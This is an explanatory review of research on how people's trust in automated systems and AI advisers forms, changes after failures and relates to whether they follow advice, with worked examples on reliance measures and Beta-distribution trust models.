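Yazan and colleagues also measured *AI literacy* by asking people how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. People who rated themselves as more literate trusted the assistant's competence less (−0.14) but were more likely to side with it against the experts (0.18). By a rough calculation, a person one standard deviation more literate than average would have had about a 66% chance of switching from approval to rejection, compared with 57% for an average person with the same level of trust.

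Yazan and colleagues offer two untested explanations. Literate people may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have used its advice without thinking it very competent. A third possibility is that they found the arguments convincing. The researchers counted a final rejection of the budget as following the assistant, so their results can't distinguish deference to an AI from agreement with what it wrote. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, so the results also don't show whether literate people relied on the assistant more appropriately.

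Self-rated AI literacy may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. A person who knows the vocabulary may rate themselves highly without being able to tell when a chatbot is wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research that used objective tests and found that people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

Experience with AI had a different pattern from literacy. People who used chatbots more often reported more trust in the assistant's competence (0.25), but frequency of use had no clear direct relationship with their decision. Frequent use may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. Measuring the same people's trust before and after they start using a chatbot would help separate these possibilities.

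## How far trust decides whether people follow advice

People who trust an automated system more than others do are only slightly more likely to use it or follow its advice. From ten articles, Patton collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and their dependence on automation. The average was about 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in dependence. If trust and dependence are both normally distributed, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also depend on automation more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

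The dissertation lists correlations that range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, or slightly more if larger samples are given more weight. In places, it gives the average as 0.13 or 0.11 instead. In the journal article *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also conclude that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

In a separate analysis, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but trust rose twice as much. For example, if a better navigation system raised drivers' average trust from 50 to 70 out of 100, the share of recommendations they followed might rise only from 50% to 60%. The exact ratio depends on how researchers convert trust ratings and behaviour to a common scale.

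### What the average can hide

The 25 correlations compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person's trust changes. Suppose an update raises two drivers' trust in a navigation system. One driver's trust rises from 40 to 60, and the share of detours they follow rises from 70% to 90%. The other driver knows the back roads better. Their trust rises from 60 to 80, and the share they follow rises from 50% to 70%. Both drivers follow more detours as their trust rises, but the more trusting driver follows a smaller share both before and after the update.

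Imprecise measurement also weakens correlations. In the standard model of measurement error, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities (their consistency, from 0 to 1). If a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a short record of behaviour has 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.24. Even then, trust would account for only about 6% of the variation in dependence.

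Some samples were tiny. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from one of Muir and Moray's pasteurisation experiments, which had six operators, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. But chance doesn't explain all the variation between studies. In one study with 360 people, the correlation between trust and compliance was 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and 0.09 when it did more.

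Selective reporting, by contrast, may have made the average slightly too high. Patton notes that one article reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance.

Experiments may also leave out the decisions in which trust matters most. Participants in Patton's own experiments had to work with the automation before they could choose whether to use it. Outside the laboratory, a person with no trust in a self-driving car may never switch the system on, and an experiment that makes everyone try the system can't detect that.

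Other studies examine whether reliability affects behaviour partly by changing trust, which statisticians call *mediation*. Suppose a more reliable navigation system raises drivers' trust by one point on a seven-point scale and the share of recommendations they follow by 20 percentage points. Suppose also that, among drivers with equally reliable systems, the share followed is 6 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust. The increase in trust would then account for 6 of the 20 points, and the other 14 would come about in other ways.

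Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on dependence. The correlation between trust and dependence across people can still be low, because reliability can strongly affect trust even if trust has only a modest effect on dependence. However, the experimenters varied reliability, not trust. A driver who notices that the system's routes are good may both trust it more and follow it more, even if the added trust has no effect on whether they follow it.

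Trust may be more closely related to how much people watch a system than to whether they use it. In the eye-tracking results Patton reviewed, the average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.31, so people who trusted the automation more looked at it less. Patton suggests that monitoring may therefore be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the average combines only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six of the operators in Muir and Moray's study.

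### Army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested whether trust predicts use of automation among 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators simultaneously monitored instruments, handled radio communications, tracked a target and managed resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and if their performance on a task fell too low, a prompt suggested automating it. The automation was about 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% in the other two.

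Before the trials, the aviators answered a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they completed Jian and colleagues' trust checklist. Those with a higher tendency to trust also gave higher ratings on the checklist. But neither measure predicted how long aviators left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted a prompt.

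The type of task made a much larger difference. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and instrument monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues suggest that tasks needing continuous adjustment are natural ones to hand over. Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch on the automation when they reported a heavier workload. They tended to leave it on for longer when they had switched it on at their own initiative than when a prompt had suggested it.

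These results are weak evidence that trust has no effect on use. With 17 participants, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.48 to 0.48, which includes Patton's average and considerably stronger relationships. The aviators also used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels seemed good enough, but five minutes may also have been too short for busy people to notice the difference.

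### A stronger correlation with an AI fact-checker

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI fact-checking, reports a closer relationship between trust and following advice. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and its degree of certainty, and participants could open two documents of evidence. They then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Trust, which they rated at the end, correlated at 0.425 with how often they used the verdict. Trust would therefore account for about 18% of the variation, nine times as much as in Patton's review.

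This figure is open to doubt because it conflicts with other correlations that Warren and colleagues report. Participants were in three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and the correlation within each group is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed greatly in both trust and use, and they did not clearly differ in either. The two sets of figures therefore can't both be right if they describe the same measures.

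Even if the positive figure is right, it doesn't show that trust caused people to use the verdicts. Participants rated their trust after the task, so agreeing with the AI more often may have led them to trust it more. The questionnaire also covered both beliefs and intentions, so it measured something closer to behaviour than attitude alone.

More trust would not have led to better decisions either, because half of the AI's verdicts were wrong and people would have gained nothing by using more of them indiscriminately. On average, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no clear difference to these rates.

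### Trust compared with self-confidence

A person deciding whether to use automation can usually do the task themselves instead. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability. Suppose one driver rates their trust in a navigation system at 70 and their confidence in their own choice of road at 80, while another rates them at 50 and 40. Only the second driver has a reason to follow the system, even though the first trusts it more, because only the second trusts it more than their own judgment.

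Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, about 150 students ran a simulated warehouse, dispatching each truck as soon as it was full while matching parcels by their barcodes. An automated alert, which was right in 13 of 15 cases, could tell them when to dispatch a truck. After trying the task with and without the alert, students decided twice whether to have it on.

Students who never chose the alert trusted it less than the others did, but those who chose it once and those who chose it twice trusted it about equally. Self-confidence differed across all three groups, as did the gap between self-confidence and trust. Students who chose the alert twice had the lowest self-confidence. Average self-confidence was about a point higher than average trust on a ten-point scale, yet students still chose the alert more than half the time. These results don't fit a simple rule that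 people use automation whenever they rate their trust in it above their self-confidence.

Students who first did the task by hand were later more likely to choose the alert than those who began with it, although the gap between trust and self-confidence was the same in both groups. Patton suggests that doing the task by hand first made the alert's benefits easier to see.

In the second experiment, 50 people tried to identify which of 5 to 20 ships on a screen was following or shadowing their own. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ships and raised accuracy from 26% to 43%. People's use of the aid correlated at 0.25 with their trust and at 0.27 with trust minus self-confidence, though both correlations were just short of statistical significance. Use of the aid was almost unrelated to how well people performed alone (a correlation of 0.007), so those who needed it most were no more likely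 to turn it on. Patton describes a similar result from a 2003 study of route planning, in which people who planned poorly by themselves were no more likely to use an automated planner.

The third experiment used the same task with 86 people and 2, 15 or 28 ships.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust in the aid | 3.2 | 3.2 to 3.3 | 3.5 |
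| Self-confidence | 3.3 | 2.3 to 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Trials with the aid turned on | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose sharply as the number of ships increased from 2 to 15. Trust hardly changed, but self-confidence fell by about a point. Across individual choices, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence and 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence. This difference accounted for about 10% of the variation in use, and self-confidence alone for about 8%, so adding trust improved the prediction only a little. When Patton included the number of ships in the analysis, self-confidence still predicted use but trust no longer did.

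In all three experiments, people gave their ratings after at least some of their choices. Someone who had just declined the aid might have reported high self-confidence partly to justify the decision. Self-confidence also had a correlation of only 0.34 with how well people did without the aid.

Self-confidence may matter less when an aid is always on and people only decide whether to accept its advice. Rebecca Wiczorek and Joachim Meyer tested such an aid in a 2019 experiment and found that trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Patton suggests that switching automation on and agreeing with it may be different decisions.

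People sometimes have to choose between automated and human advice. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues asked participants to screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many participants made little use of either. Among those who did use the advice, people who liked the automation more than the human adviser shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither greater liking for the automation nor greater trust in it predicted whose advice they followed.

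### Workload, effort, risk and freedom to choose

A busy person may use automation they don't trust because they can't do everything themselves. Patton cites several experiments in which people depended more on an aid when their tasks became harder. But *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of difficulty. People who find a task hard may rely on the aid even when they would do better alone. The aid may also make more errors on a hard task, and people who notice them may trust and use it less. In fog, a driver might depend more on a lane-keeping system but also see it lose the lane markings more often.

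How much people use an aid also depends on which task becomes harder. In Patton's warehouse, students did worse at both jobs when the barcodes were more similar, but they did not use the truck alert more. Their confidence in dispatching trucks by hand had not fallen, so they may not have noticed that they needed more help. In the ship experiments, the number of ships affected the automated task itself, and people used the aid more with the most ships than with the fewest. In the second experiment, they turned it on in 52% of trials with 5 ships and 63% with 20, although use did not clearly differ across all four levels of difficulty.

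Switching automation on and off takes effort. In research Patton describes, people who could choose between levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In another study, people with seven hours of training changed levels more often than newcomers, perhaps because switching took them less thought.

Risk can change both how much people use a system and how closely that use is related to trust. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley propose that a system's errors affect behaviour through trust only if people have a clear choice and take a risk by depending on the system. A student who loses nothing by following bad advice may follow it without trusting it, and so may a delivery driver whose employer allows no other route. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* cites evidence that trust and reliance are more closely related when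 combat systems are more complex and situations are less familiar.

Hoff and Bashir also suggested that trust affects reliance less when people have little freedom to decide or can't tell how much the automation helps them. Laboratory experiments can therefore easily produce a near-zero correlation between trust and reliance, since participants often have little at stake and have to do the task the experimenter's way.

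### Following the right advice

Even if we could predict exactly how often people follow advice, we would not know whether they follow the right advice. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring this with two ratios. People first answer a question alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which the person switches to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which the person keeps their own answer.

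Suppose a user answers 100 questions with two options each. The user is right on 70 before seeing the advice, the AI is right on 80, and both are right on 60.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right at first | 60 | 10 |
| User wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

The advice can correct the user on 20 questions and mislead them on 10. On the other 70, the user and the AI agree, and are right on 60, so we assume the user keeps their answer. If the user adopts 12 of the 20 helpful corrections, their relative AI reliance is 60%. If they resist 7 of the 10 harmful ones, their relative self-reliance is 70%. Their final answers are right on 60 + 12 + 7 = 79 questions. This is better than the 70 they would have got right alone, but slightly worse than the 80 from always adopting the AI's answer.

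The user has some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switch in 60% of the cases where switching helps and in 30% of those where it does harm. Someone who switched in a random half of disagreements would have 50% on both ratios and be right on about 75 questions. But the AI is right in two-thirds of disagreements, so the user would have to tell good advice from bad better than they do to beat it. They lose 8 correct answers by rejecting helpful corrections and keep only 7 by resisting harmful ones. With the same relative AI reliance of 60%, they would have to resist at least 9 of the 10 harmful corrections to do better than the AI.

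Simpler measures, such as how often a user agrees with the AI or switches to its answer, don't capture these differences. The user's final answer matches the AI's on 85 questions, and they switch in 15 of 30 disagreements. A user who switched at random could have the same figures but would be right on four fewer questions. Accuracy alone is also incomplete, because a user who always adopts the AI's answer scores 80 but has a relative self-reliance of zero.

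The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment in which explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. In the example of 100 questions, people who switched to the AI's answer in an extra 10% of all disagreements would gain two right answers and lose one.

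The ratios use only disagreements in which either the person or the AI is right, and there may be few of these. At the rates in the example, a person who answered 20 questions would get wrong advice after a correct answer only about twice, so their relative self-reliance would probably be 0%, 50% or 100%. Researchers can combine participants to get a stable average, but they can't say much about any one person. Asking people to answer before they see the advice may also make them more attached to their own view than a driver who hears the recommendation first.

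*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, found no agreed way to measure it. Twenty of the studies had participants answer before they saw the advice, and 20 used novices. Seven studies reported that a change such as adding explanations improved appropriate reliance, five reported that such a change made reliance less appropriate, and six gave no explicit effect. Some of this disagreement may come from the measures, because a change that makes people follow more advice of every kind will improve the ratio for accepting correct advice and worsen the one for rejecting wrong advice.

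### Calibrated trust as a research aim

Researchers often try to calibrate people's trust, expecting appropriate reliance to follow. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers measure trust and reliance in largely the same way, although they are different concepts. A typical experiment makes an AI more or less trustworthy and records how often participants follow it. If participants follow the more trustworthy AI more often, the researchers may call their trust calibrated, their reliance appropriate, or both.

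This is a serious problem because trust and dependence are only weakly correlated. If people's behaviour mostly reflects workload, self-confidence and the lack of an alternative, it can't show whether their trust is calibrated. Benk and Sokol support their claim with examples rather than a count of studies, so the extent of the problem is uncertain. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 also collected subjective ratings, but the reviewers selected studies with unusually careful measures of behaviour.

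Measuring trust and reliance separately would let researchers find out when calibrating trust helps. In the example of 100 questions, a researcher could tell users that the AI is right on 80, ask how many they now expect it to get right, and then see whether either ratio improves.

Patton also questions calibration as a way to control use, but gives another reason to care about trust. Operators who have to depend on a system they distrust may feel stressed and watch it closely, leaving less attention for other work. If they trusted the system, they might use it just as much but with less strain, a difference that measuring use alone would not show.

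Benk and Sokol base a broader objection on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, the options and possible outcomes are known, so it makes sense to ask whether advice is correct. In a *large-world* problem, people may not know all the options or what might happen, and their goals may change as they think. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the AI's answer was justified, but the AI had answered too narrow a question. Turning back or waiting for the fog to clear might have been better than taking either path.

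They therefore propose that AI systems should also help people work out their goals and options, and decide whether to delegate the choice. They acknowledge that such help would be hard to evaluate, because people tend to judge decisions by their outcomes. Their objection is weaker when the question is narrow and the answer can be checked. If a driver only wants to reach work as early as possible, the faster of two roads is the right answer. If the driver also wants a quiet drive and may need to collect a child on the way, a system that is right about the faster road 95% of the time may still give poor advice.

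## How trust changes with experience

Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* that most studies measure trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment. A rating of 60 out of 100 could come from a driver whose trust in a navigation system has been rising for weeks, or from one who trusted it completely until yesterday. Repeated ratings show how trust forms, how far it falls after a failure and whether it recovers.

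### First impressions

People form expectations of a system before they have seen it work. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied these expectations in 240 US adults who used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time on checking grammar, 60% on planning a day's travel and 90% on answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

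Participants who were more inclined to trust automation in general gave higher first estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point scale of this tendency. Experience with one task also affected expectations of the next. When a participant's last estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues call this carry-over irrational because, in their experiment, the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at travel planning. But participants could not have known that. The same assistant did all three tasks, so seeing it fail at grammar gave them some reason to doubt its travel plans. How much doubt is justified depends on how strongly a system's abilities are usually correlated.

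### Two models of changing trust

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray published an early model of how trust changes over time, based on their simulated pasteurisation plant. It is a *time-series model*, which predicts a quantity partly from its own earlier values. As Guo and Yang describe it, current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, on how well the task is going and on whether the automation has just failed. A simplified version with invented weights shows how this works:

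trust now = 0.6 × previous trust + 0.4 × performance − 20 if there was a fault

Suppose a driver's trust in a navigation system is 80 and the system's performance stays at 80. Trust also stays at 80 until a fault cuts it to 60. It then climbs to 68, 73 and 76 over the next three trips, closing 40% of the remaining gap each time. In this version, the fall would be just as large after three hundred trips as after three, because the equation's only record of past trips is the previous level of trust.

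Guo and Yang's model accounts for the amount of past experience. It represents trust as a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. Roughly, *a* is the weight of a person's good experience with the system and *b* the weight of their bad experience, including any impressions from before they used it. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a separate fixed weight to *b*.

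Suppose a driver starts with *a* = *b* = 2, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3.

| After | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trips | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| One success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| One failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Ten more successes | 17 | 5 | 0.77 |
| An eleventh success | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

The first success raises trust by 10 points and the fifth by less than 3. A failure after the fifth success lowers trust by 19 points, to below its level after the first trip, and the driver needs eleven more successes to regain the lost trust. Failures lower trust less as the driver gains experience. After 100 trips with 90 successes, trust would be 0.74, and another failure would lower it by less than 2 points.

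If the system's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at a level that depends on the two weights:

*r* × success weight / (*r* × success weight + (1 − *r*) × failure weight)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust settles at 0.75 for a system that is right 90% of the time and at 0.44 for one that is right 70% of the time. If we interpret trust as the share of successes the driver expects, a driver who gives failures extra weight will keep undertrusting both systems, however long they use them.

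Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. An automated detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, warned them of possible threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the researchers estimated that person's starting values and weights from some of the person's ratings and the complete records of the other 38. The typical error (the root mean square error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly smaller than the errors of the earlier models they tested, including Lee and Moray's. For most people, the estimated weight of a failure was larger than that of a success.

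With an error of 7 points, the model can still distinguish a trusting user from a sceptical one. But in the driver's example, every success after the first changes trust by less than 7 points. The model may therefore predict a person's general level of trust better than their reaction to any one event.

Guo and Yang also identified three types of user, whom they call Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers. The model should fit Bayesian decision makers best, since it assumes that people revise their trust steadily to match the system's record. It probably fits oscillators worst, because predicted trust can only rise after a success and fall after a failure, and their ratings may swing for other reasons, such as boredom or a change of mood.

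Because the model assumes constant reliability, it adjusts too slowly when reliability changes. Suppose an update cuts the navigation system's reliability from 90% to 50% after the driver's first 100 trips. After 20 more trips, ten of them failures, the driver's modeled trust is 0.62, well above the new reliability, because old successes count as much as recent failures. A driver who noticed the change might reasonably ignore the old record.

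### A malfunction in an automated car

Two driving-simulator experiments in Germany tracked people's trust during their first drive in an automated car. In the first, 31 people travelled 23 miles on a motorway in a car that could overtake by itself, and played Tetris while it drove. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For 16 of them, the car malfunctioned about halfway through, signalling a fault, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road. The second experiment, with 47 people, was similar, but the researchers told about half the participants beforehand what could cause a malfunction.

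| | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, malfunction without prior information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, malfunction with prior information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the first experiment, trust in the group without a malfunction rose from 4.88 at the start to 5.72 after the last manoeuvre. In the other group, the malfunction lowered trust by about 0.6 points, but one good manoeuvre restored it, and the two groups did not clearly differ at the end. Trust recovered much faster than in the Beta example, perhaps because the car had stopped safely. The fall may be slightly exaggerated because participants answered a longer questionnaire at that point, which may have made them more critical. Trust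 also dipped a little then in the group without a malfunction.

In the first experiment, the car also asked everyone to take over the driving twice, as it would when it reached the limits of what it could handle. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point after the first request and soon recovered. After the second request, trust was still falling at the final rating, even though the car had taken control again by then. Repeated requests may damage trust for longer, but one later rating isn't enough to tell how long the effect would have lasted.

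In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the car's sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These participants also experienced such a stop during practice. After the malfunction, their trust fell by 0.08 points, compared with 0.47 among people without the information. Learning about the weakness did not clearly lower trust before the drive.

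The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a stop during practice, without being told why, and their trust still fell when it happened again. But the evidence is weak, because the two groups with a malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested for a drop in trust within each group but not whether the drops differed.

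Trust can also be stable without being well calibrated. Someone who knows about the glare and someone who has forgotten about an unexplained stop could give the car the same overall rating, but only the first would know to watch it closely beside a white lorry.

### Whether a sharp fall is irrational

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Biswas and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that trust falls further than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, would justify. People may then reject an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative.

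Trust can fall much more after a failure than it rises after a success even when a person is rational. If the driver with *a* = 7 and *b* = 2 follows Bayes' rule, so that successes and failures both have a weight of 1, another success would raise trust from 0.78 to 0.80, while a failure would lower it to 0.70. The fall is three and a half times the size of the rise because someone who expects success learns more from a failure. To show that people give failures extra weight, researchers have to compare reactions to failures with this benchmark rather than with reactions to successes.

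One failure can also reveal a general weakness. If a navigation system sends a driver to a bridge that closed a month ago, the driver may infer that its map is out of date and missing other closures. It would then be sensible to trust the system much less. The same loss of trust would not be justified if the delay came from an accident two minutes earlier, because no system could have accounted for it.

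Reliance also depends on how serious an error would be. A driver might still expect a navigation system to be right 90% of the time but stop using it on the way to the airport, where one wrong turn could mean a missed flight. Their behaviour would look like algorithm aversion even though their estimate of the system's accuracy had hardly changed.

A reasonable loss of trust after a failure can still lead someone to abandon a useful system. Suppose the driver in the Beta example chooses the faster road 60% of the time without help and follows the system only when their trust in it exceeds 0.60. The failure cuts their trust to 0.58, so they stop using the system and never see the eleven successes that would restore it. If the system is really right 90% of the time, they make 30 fewer correct choices in every 100.

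Biswas and colleagues compared people's reactions with Bayes' rule. At the start of each task, they asked participants what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. These answers show how firmly a person holds their first estimate. For example, someone who starts at 70 and gives that estimate the weight of nine earlier observations should move up 3 points after a correct answer or down 7 after a wrong one. In the actual trials, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far (52%) as the rule required.

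This result doesn't fit the idea that people generally overreact to an AI's errors. The main analysis pools right and wrong answers, so it can't rule out a difference in how people respond to them, but the example limits how large that difference could be. By Bayes' rule, the changes in the estimate after a right and a wrong answer should differ by 10 points. At 52% of that, they differ by about 5. If a wrong answer lowered the estimate by more than 7 points, a right answer would have to lower it too. Overreaction to errors is therefore unlikely among people with high expectations, but possible among those who expected little of the AI.

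The benchmark relies on participants' hypothetical answers, many of which made no sense, such as a lower estimate after a correct answer than after a wrong one. The strictest analysis used only 3,430 of the possible updates, though the figure was similar, at 47%, when looser rules allowed 5,670. People may also find it hard to imagine how they would react, in which case the study compares their behaviour with an inaccurate prediction.

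The experiment also differs from the situations in which people are said to abandon algorithms. On every trial, participants saw whether the AI was right, even when they had answered themselves, so they could still learn about it while avoiding it. They reported their estimates throughout, which may have encouraged them to change their minds gradually. The results are therefore evidence against overreaction in people's beliefs, but people may still give up an algorithm too soon after an error.

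### Learning too slowly

People who adjust their estimates only half as far as the evidence justifies hold mistaken expectations for longer. Suppose the person whose starting estimate of 70% carries the weight of nine observations sees the AI get three of the next ten answers right. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to about 49%. If they move half as far, it will be about 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy of 30%. This matters because participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

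Hutchinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in maritime experiments published in 2022 and 2023, in which people classified vessels with help from an automated aid. Participants adjusted their use of the aid to its reliability, but slowly, and they used it too little at first. Early under-use may be sensible with an unfamiliar system, but it becomes a problem if it continues after the aid has proved reliable.

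People can get better at using an automated system without outside help if they learn the result of each decision. In one of Schuler's experiments, 125 people looked for threats with an imperfect alarm while also doing a tracking task. Over time, they moved closer to the strategy Schuler had calculated to be best, and adjusted separately to how often alarms were right and how often silences were right. In another experiment, people who also received information about these likelihoods adapted slightly faster. Some gave up accuracy in finding threats to spend more time on tracking.

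### Apologies and other repairs

Designers can wait for new successes to restore trust, or try to repair it directly. In 2019, Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed that machines could apologise, deny responsibility or promise to do better when trust is too low, and give warnings when it is too high (described in Henrique and Santos, 2025, *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*). Later experiments found that such messages influence trust.

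Whether an apology or explanation should restore trust depends on the information it contains. "Sorry for the delay" gives a driver no reason to expect better routes, so any trust it restores is unearned. "The map did not include the bridge closure, and an update has now added it" gives the driver a reason to put less weight on the failure. In the Beta example, reducing that weight from 3 to 1 would leave trust at 0.70 instead of 0.58, and restoring it would take four successes instead of eleven. But if the update did not fix the map, the explanation would cause overtrust.

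Correcting an error doesn't necessarily restore trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses with a simulated human adviser. In some conditions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was invalid. Either the adviser or an AI assistant then corrected the mistake, so everyone ended up with a valid schedule. People still trusted the adviser less after a corrected mistake and were less willing to consult them again.

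The AI did not gain the trust that the adviser lost. People who saw the AI correct the adviser's mistake did not trust it clearly more than people who saw no mistake, and whether the adviser called on the AI or it stepped in automatically made no clear difference. The experiment measured the loss of trust in a person after a single session, so it can't show whether a machine that corrected its own error would lose less trust. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which later corrections partly restored trust after a conspicuous error.

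### Assistance that adapts to trust

A system could monitor users' trust continuously and change its behaviour when trust seems too high or too low, instead of repairing trust after a failure. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public who answered school science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, people answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

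Without any intervention, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Across versions of the study, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is much higher than Patton's average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence, but it compares the average switching rate at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between people and between problems. The results therefore show that people switch more often as trust rises, but not that trust predicts individual decisions well.

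If a person's last trust rating was below 5, the adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer. If the rating was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Otherwise, it showed only the answer and its confidence.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, but one used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, with 30 people in each condition. When trust was low, adaptation reduced the share of correct answers that people rejected from 65% to 44%. When trust was high, it reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted from 56% to 42%. The accuracy of final decisions at these moments rose from 58% to 68%. Adaptive explanations generally worked better than explanations shown every time. Showing the doctors reasons in favour of the AI's answer with every diagnosis made them less accurate overall.

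Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delays. Making people wait ten seconds before they could accept advice reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message that "the AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer did not help. The AI did no extra thinking during that time, so the message gave people no new reason to accept the answer.

The rule depends on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do in ordinary use. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. No method scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust, on a measure that is 1 for perfect detection and falls with both missed moments and false detections.

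The rule also doesn't account for whether trust is justified. A person who rates their trust at 9 may be right if the AI is much more accurate than they are, but the assistant will keep giving them reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's trustworthiness instead of using fixed limits.

### Predicting which opinion to trust

Henrique and Santos use a *contextual bandit* instead of measuring attitudes. This type of algorithm repeatedly chooses between options based on the details of each case and learns from the resulting rewards. In their system, it receives the facts of the case, the AI's opinion and the human's opinion. It estimates the best answer, then marks each opinion as one to trust or distrust, depending on whether it matches that answer.

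They ran three such algorithms on data from earlier experiments about speed dating, the risk that released defendants would break their conditions, and the diagnosis of bowel growths. They report that the best algorithm for each dataset increased rewards by 10% to 38%. In the bowel data, a correct diagnosis earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. The scores imply that doctors were right 80% of the time alone and 85% after seeing the AI's opinion, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A neural network that used all this information was right 96% of the time.

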